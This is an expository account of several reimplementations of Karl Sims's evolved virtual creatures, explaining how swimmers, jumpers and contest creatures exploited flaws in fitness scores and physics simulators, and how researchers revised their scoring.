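Some retellings make a more serious error by combining the walkers with the cube contest. They say that Sims wanted creatures to walk to a target, but the creatures grew tall and fell onto it, so he made taller ones start further away. But the walking trials had no target, and the program measured each creature's speed from wherever it began, so starting further away would have made no difference. A 4-metre pole moved back by 10 metres would still have fallen over, and its centre of mass would still have moved 2 metres.

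## Taylor and Massey's reimplementation and Ray's variant

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, while they worked for MathEngine, an Oxford company that sold physics software to game developers. They used the company's library for the physics, which Sims had found the hardest part to write, and followed his published description closely in most other respects. The two systems shared no physics code, so an exploit that appeared in both could not be caused by a bug unique to Sims's simulator.

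### The rebuilt system

Creatures still grew from a directed graph with a controller circuit inside each node, and the neurons computed the same mix of functions as before. A typical run again bred 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, with the same shares of asexual copying, crossover and grafting. The main changes were in the bodies, the physics and the choice of parents.

| | Sims | Taylor and Massey |
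|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Rectangular blocks | Cylinders with round ends |
| Effectors | Apply a force | Turn a joint towards a target angle |
| Joint physics | Featherstone's method | Constraint solver |
| Time step | 1/30 to 1/150 s, adaptive | Generally 1/20 s |
| Drag | Proportional to speed | Proportional to speed squared |
| Trial length | About 10 s | 10 to 50 s |
| Parents | In proportion to score | Contests between random pairs |
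| Run time | About 3 hours on 32 processors | 4 to 8 hours on one PC |

Collisions between the round-ended cylinders, or "sphyls", took little computation to detect. A sphyl consists of every point within a fixed radius of a line segment, so two sphyls touch when the distance between their segments falls to the sum of their radii. Sphyls also lack the corners that Sims's jumpers had knocked together to launch themselves.

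The new effectors worked like a damped spring. For a joint with a single axis, the turning force has the form:

torque = *k* × (target angle − current angle) − *d* × (turning speed)

The first term pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second slows the joint so that it does not swing far past. Taylor and Massey found that useful movements evolved much faster with these effectors, probably because an oscillating signal now swings a limb through a definite arc, whereas an oscillating force may slam a light limb against its limits and barely move a heavy one. Taylor and Massey also raised the chance that a new controller component would be an oscillator, and they set the maximum number of body parts at between 4 and 10.

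The top 60 creatures survived unaltered. To fill each of the other 240 places, the program picked two creatures at random and, nine times out of ten, bred from the one with the higher score, however small or large its lead. Suppose one creature scores ten times as much as each of the other 59 survivors. Under Sims's rule, it would have about 35 of the 240 offspring. Under Taylor and Massey's, if the pairs came from the whole population, it would be the main parent of only one or two. It would also be the second parent of two or three more, because the program drew second parents at random from the top 60. An exploit could not take over the population in one generation, but one creature's descendants could still fill the top 60 places in about five generations if they all inherited it.

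The PCs were mid-range, mostly with 400 MHz Celeron processors. At 240 new creatures per generation, even a 50-generation run involves 12,000 tests, which would take 33 hours at ten seconds each. Taylor and Massey's simulation ran only somewhat faster than real time, so much of the saving must have come from cutting tests short. The program discarded any creature whose controller had no connection to its joints. It stopped a test a third of the way through if the creature had not moved, and halfway through if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the previous generation's weakest survivor had covered in a full test.

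### What evolved

A large proportion of the swimmers were snake-like. Some others, including two that Taylor and Massey named "Breast Stroke" and "Two Legged Kicker", pushed against the water with appendages. A few swam with a corkscrew motion.

The new drag rule suited creatures that swam like snakes or corkscrews, because a sphyl met drag when it moved sideways but not when it slid along its length. A wave or spiral passing down the body could therefore push it forward, much as in Sims's water snakes.

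Paddlers had to work differently from Sims's because a round limb cannot turn edge-on like a flat flipper. Since drag increased with the square of speed, they could instead push themselves along with a fast stroke and a slow return. At twice the speed, a limb meets four times the drag for half the time, so the fast stroke delivers twice the total push of the slow one, whereas under Sims's drag rule the two would have cancelled.

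Taylor and Massey wrote less about crawlers. Some crawlers moved using the whole body, and others pushed themselves along with appendages. Taylor and Massey do not mention creatures that toppled, but they also do not say whether they used Sims's settling phase, so the omission is weak evidence that toppling no longer occurred.

Taylor and Massey report no runs for jumping, following a light or competing for a cube, so their reimplementation could not show whether self-launching jumpers would evolve again. In *Artificial Life Techniques for Generating Controllers for Physically Modelled Characters*, Taylor knew of no work since Sims's contest that had evolved both the bodies and the controllers of competing creatures.

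The published creatures are a selected sample. Taylor and Massey often checked a run after a few generations and continued it only if something interesting or unusual seemed to be evolving, so ordinary snakes may have been even more common than the published pictures suggest.

Judging by eye, Miconi and Channon thought Taylor and Massey's results "do not compare favourably" to Sims's. They admitted that this judgment is partly subjective, and they were introducing their own reimplementation. The limit on body parts and the short time spent on crawlers may explain some of the difference. Without measured speeds, readers also have to judge by eye, from the pictures and the YouTube videos mentioned on Taylor and Massey's publication page.

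### Swimmers that pushed once and coasted

At first, Taylor and Massey scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved during the trial. This often selected swimmers that gave a single thrust, drifted and soon slowed to a halt, because most random creatures in the early generations did worse. The loophole was in the scoring, since coasting breaks no law of physics.

Repeating the push would have carried these swimmers further, but in many runs their descendants never evolved to do it. The population had reached a local optimum, a design that scores better than its close variants but worse than some very different design. Paddling needs a rhythm, and a mutation that adds one may also spoil the original push.

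Sims had given extra weight to speed late in the trial to counter creatures that pushed off once and then coasted. Taylor and Massey found that this kind of scoring helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. Their method of choosing parents may be one reason. If the weighting lowers a coaster's score from 0.4 to 0.27 metres per second while its rivals score 0.05, the coaster still beats every rival it meets and has as many offspring as before. The weighting helps only once a steady swimmer appears that can outscore the coaster.

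Their drag rule may also have weakened the remedy. Under Sims's rule, a drifting creature loses the same fraction of its speed every second. Under the squared rule, drag fades faster than speed does, and a creature that starts at *v*₀ has this speed after *t* seconds:

*v* = *v*₀ ÷ (1 + *b* × *v*₀ × *t*)

Here *b* depends on the creature's mass and the strength of the drag. The invented drifter from Sims's water starts at 2 metres per second. If the squared rule gives it the same drag at the start, it is still moving at 0.33 metres per second after ten seconds, compared with 0.01 under Sims's rule. When speed in the last quarter counts three times as much, its weighted average is 0.60 instead of 0.27. A paddler moving at a steady 0.3 would beat it under Sims's rule but lose badly under the squared rule. Taylor and Massey's coasters slowed to a halt, so their drag was probably stronger than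 this and the effect smaller.

Taylor and Massey thought that a longer trial might have favoured repeated strokes in some cases. But a 50-second trial takes up to five times as much computing as a 10-second one, and a creature may still stop swimming after the scoring ends, however long the trial is.

Giving more weight to the late part of a trial meant measuring movement in separate slices of time, so Taylor and Massey also had to decide which directions of movement to count. A creature could score well by swimming in circles if movement in any direction counted in every slice, but counting only one direction would give no score to a fast creature that swam straight at right angles to it. They made what they called pragmatic choices, and found that even "move forwards" took considerable experimentation to score properly.

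### Bodies that unfolded

Some creatures folded themselves up at the start and then unfolded in a particular direction, which shifted their centre of mass and raised their scores. Taylor and Massey do not say whether this happened in water or on land, but it is easier to picture on land. Four 1-metre rods, hinged end to end, could fold into a bundle 1 metre long, with its centre half a metre from either end. If one rod gripped the ground while the others unfolded into a straight line, the centre of mass would end up 2 metres from the gripping end. That is a shift of 1.5 metres from unfolding alone, which over ten seconds would score 0.15 metres per second. In water the gain would be smaller, because only drag would hold the first rod back.

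Like falling, this trick moves a creature only once, by a distance that depends on the length of its body. Sims's settling phase would not have prevented it, because these creatures folded and unfolded under their own power after the trial began.

Taylor and Massey tried other distance measures, including the distance moved by the body part that moved least. In the example, the gripping rod stays in place, so the creature scores zero. The same measure would remove most of the reward for toppling. When a 4-metre tower of four equal blocks falls, its centre of mass moves 2 metres sideways, but the centre of its bottom block moves only half a metre. The measure still rewards coasting, though, because all the parts of a coasting body travel together.

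Bongard and Paul used a similar measure and the same physics library in *Investigating Morphological Symmetry and Locomotive Efficiency using Virtual Embodied Evolution* (2000). They bred creatures made of identical spheres joined by links, and recorded how far north the southernmost sphere ended up. They explained in a footnote that this prevents "linear, passive agents" of the kind found in Sims's work, presumably tall bodies that fell over.

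Bongard and Paul still had trouble with tumbling. Flat bodies, with every sphere in one vertical plane, rolled unrealistically within that plane, so the researchers gave these bodies a symmetry value of zero. In five of their ten runs, the score was distance multiplied by symmetry, so flat bodies scored zero. In the other five, it was distance multiplied by one minus symmetry, so a flat body that tumbled would have scored its full distance.

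Taylor and Massey concluded that, whatever formula they used, creatures often seemed able to score highly without doing the intended task. They thought a careful enough formula could presumably rule out each trick, but every added rule took them further from their original hope of giving the program a short, general description of a task and letting it find the creature. Simple formulas did sometimes produce good swimmers, so they considered the goal partly met. They also began experiments with partly separated populations, which might keep one early trick from taking over a whole run, but had not done enough to say whether this helped.

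### Creatures that blew apart

The rebuilt system also allowed small gaps to open at a creature's joints, which could not happen in Sims's simulator. Sims used Featherstone's method, which describes a body by the angles of its joints, so connected blocks cannot separate. MathEngine's library instead treated each joint as a constraint that the connected parts had to satisfy, and at every step a solver calculated the forces needed to hold them together. This approach allows gaps, but it can handle bodies with closed loops and many simultaneous contacts.

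To close the gaps, the library used Baumgarte stabilization, which makes each joint behave as if a damped spring were pulling it shut. If *C* is the size of the gap, *C*′ its rate of change and *C*″ its acceleration, the solver aims for:

*C*″ + 2*α* × *C*′ + *β*² × *C* = 0

With positive values of *α* and *β*, the gap shrinks towards zero, provided the time steps are short enough.

Fast movement makes this difficult. If a point circles a pivot 1 metre away once a second, a program that moves it in a straight line for one step of 0.05 seconds leaves it 4.8 centimetres too far from the pivot. At three turns a second, the error is 37 centimetres. With Sims's shortest step, the two errors would be about 1 millimetre and 8 millimetres. A working library uses a better method to correct its joints, but long steps and high speeds still leave larger errors to correct. A large correction can also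 create high speeds, which increase the error at the next step.

Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still sometimes evolved movements too violent for the simulation's time step. Numerical errors built up until the solver failed to find a solution. The program then calculated incorrect velocities, and the body parts appeared to blow apart in random directions. A shorter step would have made the simulation more stable, but steps a tenth as long would have extended an eight-hour run to more than three days.

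They added checks instead. The program counted the warnings that the library issued when a simulation ran into problems, and aborted a creature's trial when its total passed a threshold. It also aborted a trial at once if it found signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities.

Sims's adaptive time steps simulated violently moving creatures more accurately, while Taylor and Massey's checks discarded them. Taylor and Massey did not publish the thresholds for these checks, and a creature that gained a little false energy without triggering a warning could have passed. They report no swimmers that twitched for speed, but without energy measurements, a milder version of the exploit can't be ruled out.

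Taylor and Massey doubted that another library would have solved the problem, and tests published by the game programmers Jeff Lander and Chris Hecker in Game Developer (2000) support that view. The two programmers ran a newer version of MathEngine's software and two rival products through twelve situations chosen to break them. In one, a cube weighing 5,000 kilograms landed on a cube weighing 5. Lander and Hecker had set the bounciness to zero, but MathEngine's cubes bounced anyway and the small one shot out from underneath. A stack of boxes gained energy and then crashed the program when it grew beyond 10 or 12 boxes. In another test, run on a rival product called Havok, the large cube hung from the small one. When the testers stiffened the joints, any force on the large cube made the system gain energy and explode.

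Mutation can easily produce bodies like these. A block ten times as long as its neighbour in every dimension has a thousand times the mass, the same ratio as between the two cubes. Lander and Hecker also dropped one cube onto another so that their corners met, the kind of contact that had launched Sims's jumpers. None of the three products threw a cube into the air, but in MathEngine the upper cube slid off unrealistically.

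In the second part of their review, also in Game Developer (2000), they judged MathEngine's rigid joints the best of the three but warned that simulators of the time needed "hand-holding and tuning". A game developer can tune a simulator for the objects in one game, but an evolutionary run tests thousands of new bodies with no one there to adjust the settings for each.

### Ray's exploding creatures

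Thomas Ray built his own version of Sims's system on the same library, and thanked Taylor for helping him learn to use it. Ray mostly selected creatures by eye instead of using a fitness function. He watched them move, chose one he liked, had the program make altered copies, and then chose again from those. He hoped to breed virtual pets that people could become attached to. Many of his randomly generated creatures could swim or crawl quite well before any breeding, and he first found most of the interesting ones by random search.

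Ray chose by eye which creatures to breed, which avoided the risk of a badly written fitness score, but he could still select movements that depended on errors in the physics simulation. One of his favourites, Ladder13, began as a random creature made of six flat panels in a row with six bars along each side. He liked its form, but it hardly moved, so he selected for motion. Its parts moved more over the next few generations, until one of the offspring exploded.

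An explosion normally meant losing the creature, but this one produced far more motion than anything else in the family had, so Ray bred from it. In later generations he selected against the explosion itself. The creatures lasted longer and longer before exploding, until one did not explode at all. An automatic program that rewarded motion could also have selected the original exploding creature, which is a good reason for Taylor and Massey's velocity check.

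Ladder13 kept what Ray called a "fascinating residue" of its ancestry. Soon after it appears, its panels start to shake and slide through one another, turning the chain inside out. The parts scatter and spin. Then the shaking resumes and the parts return to their places, and after a pause the cycle may begin again. Ray did not explain the recovery, but the library's joint correction is the most likely cause, because it pulls separated parts back together. This fits Taylor and Massey's account, in which Ray kept creatures that broke their joint constraints temporarily and rejected those from which the library could not recover.

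Two of Ray's other creatures, Magnets02 and LittleArmShakey, also flew apart and reassembled, but they always exploded in the end. Ladder13 may sometimes have exploded too. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets Video* lists two clips of it under the heading "Exploding, or Not" and marks the first, which is about a second long, "fast explode". Ray does not say what differed between the two.

### Drag on overlapping blocks

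Ladder13's panels could slide through one another because Ray usually turned collision detection off. He had written two versions of it, and neither worked well enough. Taylor and Massey had avoided some of this difficulty by using round-ended cylinders, but Ray's creatures were made of boxes, like Sims's.

Without collisions, several boxes could occupy almost the same space, which exposed an error in the simulated water. Ray used Sims's drag rule, but his program applied it to hidden surfaces as well as exposed ones, so eight panels in one place met eight times the drag of a single panel. In real water, a solid object of that shape would push only with its outer surface.

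A simple model shows how the error could make a creature faster. Suppose a flipper sweeps backward at speed *u* relative to the body. Let *F* be the flipper's drag per unit of speed and *B* the body's. The body's forward speed *V* levels off when the two forces balance:

*F* × (*u* − *V*) = *B* × *V*, so *V* = *u* × *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*)

If *F* is a quarter of *B*, the body approaches 0.2*u* during the stroke. Eight overlapping flippers make *F* twice as large as *B*, and the body approaches 0.67*u*, more than three times as fast. The creature needs stronger muscles to maintain the stroke, but each box in Ray's system had its own effector.

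Ray reported that such structures reached unnaturally high speeds, in a straight line and in rotation. He also found that creatures sometimes built up unnatural amounts of momentum, and acknowledged that his simulated water needed more work. Since he wanted creatures that provoked an emotional response, he could accept these flaws as long as the movement was beautiful.

If the creatures had been selected for speed, the overlapping panels would have been a simulator exploit, and selection would have favoured adding more of them. Ray did use an automatic score for one task, which was to follow an object that jumped to random positions. His collection includes about a dozen of these followers, one of which was the 22,894th genotype the program had tested. He does not say whether any of them got their speed from overlapping boxes.

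## Krčah's reimplementation and its jumping towers

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, evolved jumpers, which Taylor and Massey had not done, as well as swimmers and walkers. His jumping runs exposed a loophole in the scoring, and the formula he wrote to close it created another.

Krčah (2007), in *Evolving virtual creatures revisited*, presented his program as a new implementation of Sims's creatures with all the properties of the original bodies and controllers. He simulated the physics with the Open Dynamics Engine, a free rigid-body simulator, and spread the testing over several computers. The creatures evolved a variety of swimming and walking strategies. Krčah called this a first milestone because he wanted to apply newer breeding methods to the creatures and have them solve harder tasks.

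### A different way of breeding

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) adapted NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen designed for evolving neural networks. The method changes how the program combines two parents.

Sims's crossover matched the parents' nodes by their position in a row. If one parent has nodes for a body, a leg and a tail, and a related parent has a body, a fin, a leg and a tail, this method pairs the first parent's leg with the second's fin, and its tail with the second's leg. Krčah's program gave each node, connection and neuron a permanent number when it first appeared, and offspring inherited these numbers. The program could therefore match legs descended from the same original node, even if their positions in the row differed.

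The program also used the numbers to measure how similar two creatures were, and it grouped similar creatures into species. Members of a species shared their fitness, which usually means dividing each creature's score by the number of creatures in its species. A body plan therefore loses some of its advantage as it spreads.

Krčah tested this method, Hierarchical NEAT, on walking, swimming, jumping and following a light. For each task he set a winning score and counted the tests a run needed before a creature reached it. A run failed if no creature had reached the score after 30,000 tests. Hierarchical NEAT needed about half as many tests as a standard genetic algorithm with Sims's crossover and grafting.

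In one set of comparisons, the full method failed in 8% of runs and needed about 16,700 tests on average. Without crossover, it failed in 20% of runs and needed about 22,400 tests. Without species, it also failed in 20%. The size of the first creatures mattered more. Only 3% of runs failed when the initial genotypes had two nodes, compared with 93% when they had four.

A single run of 30,000 tests took 70 minutes on seven computers, or just under one second of computing per test. The simulator ran about ten times faster than real time, so each test probably lasted around ten simulated seconds, as in Sims's work.

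Krčah's controllers closely followed Sims's and kept the central network that could coordinate the whole body, but their neurons computed 22 functions instead of Sims's 23. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), reports that creatures could evolve to follow a light without the central network, and that the choice of neuron functions had no significant effect on evolution. The second result is surprising because Miconi and Channon's creatures had been slow to evolve a rhythm without ready-made oscillators. Perhaps every set of functions Krčah compared made a rhythm easy to produce.

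### Walkers in the same system

In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) later used Krčah's program to breed walkers. They ran populations of 1,000 for 500 generations and scored each creature on how far it travelled. In some runs they also rewarded creatures for an unusual height, mass or number of moving joints.

Rewarding unusual bodies alone produced plenty of variety, but none of the creatures could move effectively. The best mixture came when each creature also competed on distance, but only against others of similar build. One such run ended with a heavy, crab-like creature, two different four-legged ones and a very tall one that hopped on one leg.

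Lehman and Stanley mention no creatures that travelled by falling over, although they considered heights of up to 1.5 metres. A uniform pole of that height would move its centre of mass 75 centimetres by toppling. They cite very tall, very light creatures as an example of bodies that are hard to make effective, which suggests that a fall gained little compared with a working gait. They do not say whether creatures had time to settle first, so toppling may have been possible but uncompetitive, or the set-up may have prevented it.

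### Towers that scored by standing still

Lehman and colleagues recount that in the first jumping runs, Krčah scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that did not move at all.

If a creature's weight is spread evenly from top to bottom, its centre of gravity starts at half its height. For a creature of height *h* that jumps a distance *j*, the score is:

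score = *h*/2 + *j*

A typical jumper scored about 14.5 centimetres, of which 7.5 came from its height before it jumped and 7 from the jump. A motionless tower 29 centimetres tall would score the same, and a 1-metre tower would score 50 centimetres. A tower with a heavy block at the top could be shorter and still match these scores.

The tower did not have to be stable, because the score was a maximum. If measurement began at once, a tower that collapsed a moment later would still be scored on its starting height.

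Towers appeared only occasionally, which is odd given how easily height raised the score. Krčah's species may have helped keep them rare, if he used species in these runs. Suppose a population contains 100 towers scoring 50 centimetres and ten jumpers scoring 14.5. Fitness sharing divides each score by the size of the species, so each tower counts for 0.5 and each jumper for 1.45, and the jumpers survive. But in preliminary runs with Krčah's system, Lehman and Stanley found that species usually failed to stop a population from converging on one kind of body.

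### Poles that turned upside down

Krčah's second score was the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block never left the ground.

In the new runs, some creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as well as before. When Krčah watched them, he found that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long, thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the part the program measured, swung up into the air.

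If the tenfold improvement is relative to the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, the foot must have risen almost 70 centimetres. A pole about that long could raise its foot that far by turning upside down.

The heavy head probably made the trick easier. Raising a uniform 1-metre, 1-kilogram pole from lying flat to standing on its other end takes about 4.9 joules, because its centre of gravity has to rise half a metre. If 900 grams of the weight are in a compact head and 100 grams in the pole, the head can stay on the ground while the pole swings up, which takes about 0.5 joules.

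The second rule again selected for height, and more strongly than the first. A uniform pole now scored its whole length for turning over, compared with half its length for standing still under the first rule.

### Which block is lowest?

The jumping score in Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* used the height of the creature's lowest part, whichever part that was at the time. Krčah's second score used the part that had been lowest at the start. Let *z*₁(*t*) be the height at time *t* of the block that started lowest, and *z*₂(*t*) to *z*ₙ(*t*) the heights of the others. The two rules, using Sims's maximum-height version, are:

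Krčah's second score = max over *t* of *z*₁(*t*)

Sims's score = max over *t* of min(*z*₁(*t*), *z*₂(*t*), …, *z*ₙ(*t*))

The two rules give the same result for a creature that hops straight up and keeps its posture, because the same block is lowest throughout. Anyone picturing an ordinary jump while writing the formula would see no difference. But when a creature turns over, another block becomes the lowest. Sims's rule then measures that block, while Krčah's still measures the one that was lowest at the start.

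For example, suppose a 1-metre pole tips over about its foot, lands flat, and then swings up about its head until it stands upside down. Its foot finishes 1 metre above the ground, so the pole scores 1 metre under Krčah's second rule. It scores zero under Sims's rule because one end was always touching the ground. If the whole pole also bounced 2 centimetres into the air, it would score 2 centimetres under Sims's rule.

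This trick can still work under Sims's rule. A creature could have a pole so light that nearly all its weight is in its head, 1 metre up. It kicks its foot off the ground and makes half a turn in the 0.45 seconds that the head takes to fall. Halfway through that time, the head has fallen only a quarter of the way and the pole is level with it, so every part of the creature is 75 centimetres above the ground, even though its centre of gravity has only fallen.

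The table gives the scores for these invented cases and for Krčah's typical jumper, treating its weight as evenly spread.

| Behaviour | Krčah's first score | Krčah's second score | Sims's maximum-height score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature hops 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Uniform 1 m pole stands still | 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform 1 m pole turns over, one end always on the ground | 50 cm | 100 cm | 0 |
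| 1 m pole with all its weight in the head flips as it falls | 100 cm | about 117 cm | 75 cm |

The last creature gains more than its own length under Krčah's second rule because its foot passes above its head before the head lands. This is an extreme case because a real pole has some weight, and a slower turn would lift the foot less before the head came down.

Another possible score is how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. The hopping creature would score 7 centimetres and all three poles would score zero. This measure also has a loophole, because a 1-metre pole that started flat and stood up on end would gain 50 centimetres without leaving the ground.

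### Would a settling phase have helped?

Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krčah let his creatures settle before measuring them. The poles were upright when they began to kick, so either he had no settling phase or the poles stayed upright through it.

A settling phase like Sims's would have helped most with the first score, although a rigid tower on a broad, flat base could have stayed up and still beaten the jumpers.

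Settling would probably also have brought down the top-heavy poles, but it would not have closed the loophole in the second score. A fallen pole could still raise its foot with its joints, though it would have to supply the energy itself, only about half a joule for the 100-gram pole. A creature would not need to be tall or turn over. If it started out resting on a 50-centimetre arm, it could shift its weight to another block, hold the arm straight up and score about 50 centimetres.

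A jumping task benefits from both a settling phase and Sims's rule. The settling phase removes energy stored in the starting pose. It would also deal with the extreme case in the table, because the heavy head would already be on the ground when scoring began. Sims's rule corrects a different fault in Krčah's second score, under which lifting one block counted as lifting the whole creature.

### What happened afterwards

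Lehman and colleagues end their account with the somersaulting poles and mention no third score. They also report no errors in the simulated physics, although Sims's creatures had launched themselves in the jumping task by knocking their corners together. Krčah's towers and poles did nothing that real objects could not do, so both problems were loopholes in the scoring.

The poles raise a question about his comparison of breeding methods, which included jumping. If the jumping score in those runs still rewarded turning over, a method could reach the winning score sooner just by finding that trick sooner. Krčah's 2008 presentation does not give the formula for the jumping score. But Hierarchical NEAT also beat the standard algorithm on the other three tasks, so its advantage does not depend on the jumping results.

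Checking for such tricks by eye would have taken a long time. Krčah's experiments used eight months of computer time, enough for roughly 700 runs that each took 70 minutes on seven machines. A score ten times higher than expected helps show which creatures to look at first, but a pole only slightly taller than a good jumper's leap would not have stood out.

Krčah later tried novelty search, which ignores the task's score and rewards creatures for behaving differently from earlier ones. Krčah (2010), in *Solving deceptive tasks in robot body-brain co-evolution by searching for behavioral novelty*, found that it beat ordinary selection when creatures had to get around a barrier, but gave no advantage in swimming. Novelty search would not favour a pole for its inflated jumping score, though it could still select the first few poles for moving in a new way. Picking out the jumpers at the end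 would still require a sound definition of a jump.

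## Later reimplementations and the cube contest

Thomas Miconi and Alastair Channon rebuilt Sims's contest between creatures at the University of Birmingham in the mid-2000s. They began with walking creatures, moved on to competing pairs, and released their source code. Neither Taylor and Massey nor Krčah reported such a contest.

In the doctoral thesis *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) describes the work as the first complete reimplementation of Sims's results. "Complete" is an overstatement, since the thesis reports walking and the cube contest but no swimming, jumping or light-following.

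### Walkers that built their own rhythm

Miconi and Channon kept Sims's blocks, mirrored limbs, crossover and grafting, but joined the blocks only with hinges. Each effector set a target turning speed for its joint. They used standard neurons, which could not oscillate on their own.

Miconi and Channon worked out how one of their crawlers produced a rhythm anyway. Its arm had two joints, and each joint's angle controlled the speed of the other. If *a* is the angle of the upper joint, *b* the angle of the lower one and *k* the strength of the connections, a simplified version of the circuit is:

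*a*′ = −*k* × *b*

*b*′ = *k* × *a*

Together these give *a*″ = −*k*² × *a*, the equation of a weight on a spring. The upper joint raised and lowered the arm while the lower joint swung the "foot", which moved backward fastest when the arm was at its lowest. The signals passed through the joints, so the body was part of the oscillator.

Most runs found such a loop. The results included crawlers with two symmetrical limbs, undulating snakes, and "bouncers" that shook one or more joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward. The most efficient creatures were rarely in a stable position.

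The rebuild also exposed a gap in Sims's published description. If a program copies a limb's wiring along with the limb, the left and right copies receive identical signals from the body, and the body cannot distinguish the signals they send back. Miconi added a genetic flag that let a connection serve the original limb, its mirror image or both. An anonymous reviewer told him that Sims had also solved the problem, using features he never published.

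### Taming the physics engine

Miconi used the Open Dynamics Engine, as Krčah did, with time steps of 1/100 of a second. He found stable settings only after long trial and error. After that, he saw no troublesome cases of creatures exploiting unphysical behaviour. He does not describe the earlier cases, so it is unclear whether they resembled Sims's twitching swimmers or self-launching jumpers.

The settings seem to have worked because they made the engine's corrections gentler. One of them, the error reduction parameter, is the fraction of a gap at a joint that the engine tries to close in each step. Miconi set it to 0.015. With a 1-centimetre gap, the engine then pulls the parts together at 1.5 centimetres per second, compared with 20 at a setting of 0.2. The gentler correction takes almost half a second to close half the gap, but it is much less likely to fling the parts past each other.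 By default, the same parameter controls how hard the engine separates overlapping bodies, so a collision is also less likely to launch a creature. A second setting makes the joints slightly springy.

Other choices probably helped. No motor could ask for more than 4 radians per second, and a motor resists a joint that turns faster than its target, so it acts as a brake on violent twitching. Sims's effectors applied a force whatever the speed. Miconi also limited the mass of a block to:

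mass = 0.8 × tanh(volume)

In the simulator's units, a block with a volume of 8 weighs only 1.3 times as much as one with a volume of 1. Blocks could still be very light, but they could not be very heavy. Very heavy blocks had caused problems for commercial engines in Lander and Hecker's tests.

Miconi judged the system "consistently realistic" by watching it. He reports no energy measurements, though the bouncers, which shook rapidly, would have been the obvious creatures to measure.

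### The contest comes back

In the first rebuilt contest, Miconi and Channon bred two populations for 500 generations and tested every creature against the other population's latest champion, as Sims had done. They scored the contest by the difference between the two creatures' distances from the cube. Sims had divided that difference by the sum of the distances, and the two formulas can rank creatures differently.

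Scoring by the plain difference in distance from the cube can favour a creature that knocks the cube away over one that holds it, which Sims's formula does not. For example, a creature that ends up touching the cube, half a metre from its centre, with its opponent 2 metres away, has a lead of 1.5 metres and scores 1.6 under Sims's formula. A creature that knocks the cube far off and finishes 3 metres from it, with the same opponent 5 metres away, has a larger lead of 2 metres but scores 1.25. Miconi and Channon report no creature that exploited this, and they used Sims's ratio in a later set of experiments.

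The competitors resembled Sims's in many ways. One pinched the cube and drew it towards its body before its opponent arrived. Another pushed away a rival that had reached the cube first, and a two-armed creature chased a cube that its opponent was pushing aside. In later runs, a many-limbed "centipede" tried to wrestle the cube from a massive creature that was holding it down with its weight.

Some controllers responded to the cube during the contest. One creature with an accordion-like appendage adjusted its path to the cube's position. Another swam along the ground with a wave-like tail, passed the cube, then used its sensor to curve back around the cube and cut off its opponent. When Miconi disabled individual connections in this second creature's controller, it slowed down or lost its way.

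Miconi kept the sloping starting plane but ran each contest for 150 simulated seconds, compared with Sims's eight, and counted only the final positions. A creature that fell on the cube within two seconds would have had to hold it against any opponent that crawled there during the next two minutes.

Falling was still useful at the start of a run. Miconi considers it a strength of the task that even the most primitive creatures differ a little in how close they get to the cube, "if only by falling down". Selection could therefore favor some creatures over others before any of them could crawl.

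### Opponents that won by doing nothing

A less obvious trick was to disrupt the other creature's controller. In early runs, a creature would evolve an effective way of moving that depended on a sensor reading of its opponent's position. Sometimes this dependence was useful, and sometimes it came from a stray connection that selection had never removed. Either way, an opponent could stop the creature from working by being somewhere unexpected, often just by staying still or falling on its side.

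Miconi and Channon call this "sensor hijacking". The idle creature broke no law of physics and did not go near the cube, so this was a loophole in the contest. It was one way a weak creature could become champion under Sims's scheme.

Miconi and Channon removed one of the two kinds of distance sensor, which left fewer inputs that could disrupt a gait. They also changed how the program selected parents, and the problem became much rarer.

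The change to selection also affected how Sims's breeding scheme compared with a new method called "2-strikes-out", which removes a creature after its second defeat. In Miconi and Channon's first version of Sims's scheme, half of each population survived every generation, and replacements often inherited material from the creatures they replaced. This version lost badly to 2-strikes-out. They then rebuilt Sims's scheme more faithfully, with 20% survival and parents chosen in proportion to their scores. Its results improved greatly, and it beat 2-strikes-out. After they revised 2-strikes-out as well, Sims's scheme still found good designs sooner, but the two performed about equally well by the end of runs of 150,000 contests.

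The first comparison made Sims's method look poor because the reimplementation was flawed. It is uncertain how much of the later improvement came from selection, since the sensors and other settings changed at the same time.

### Champions from different generations

Miconi and Channon also ran contests between champions from different generations, a test missing from Sims's papers. They took about every tenth champion from each of the two populations in a 500-generation run, then paired each champion in one set of 50 with each in the other. This required 2,500 contests, compared with 250,000 if they had used every champion.

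In one run, a champion from around generation 110 beat every sampled opponent, including those that evolved hundreds of generations later. But a descendant that got slightly closer to the cube against the current opponent replaced it almost immediately. The other population soon took the lead with a counter-strategy that this specialist could not handle but the earlier champion would have beaten.

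Even an unbeaten record within a run did not reliably predict how a creature would do against opponents from other runs. When Miconi and Channon matched champions across runs, two of the creatures that had beaten every opponent in their own runs came close to a perfect score. Several others with the same record did much worse because they had been good at beating one particular lineage.

This supports the suspicion that some lead changes in Sims's own runs were not progress. The evidence is indirect because the controllers and scoring differed from his, but the method of testing against the latest champion was the same.

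### From grabbing to fighting

Miconi next removed the cube and bred creatures to hit each other. This was awkward to score because two colliding blocks meet at the same relative speed, so a rule based on impact alone would hurt the attacker as much as the victim.

He therefore had the program pause at each collision and move one block forward by a single step while holding the other still. It recorded how far the blocks overlapped, put everything back and repeated the test with the other block. The program treated the block that caused the greater overlap as the one that had struck, and damaged the other in proportion to their relative speed.

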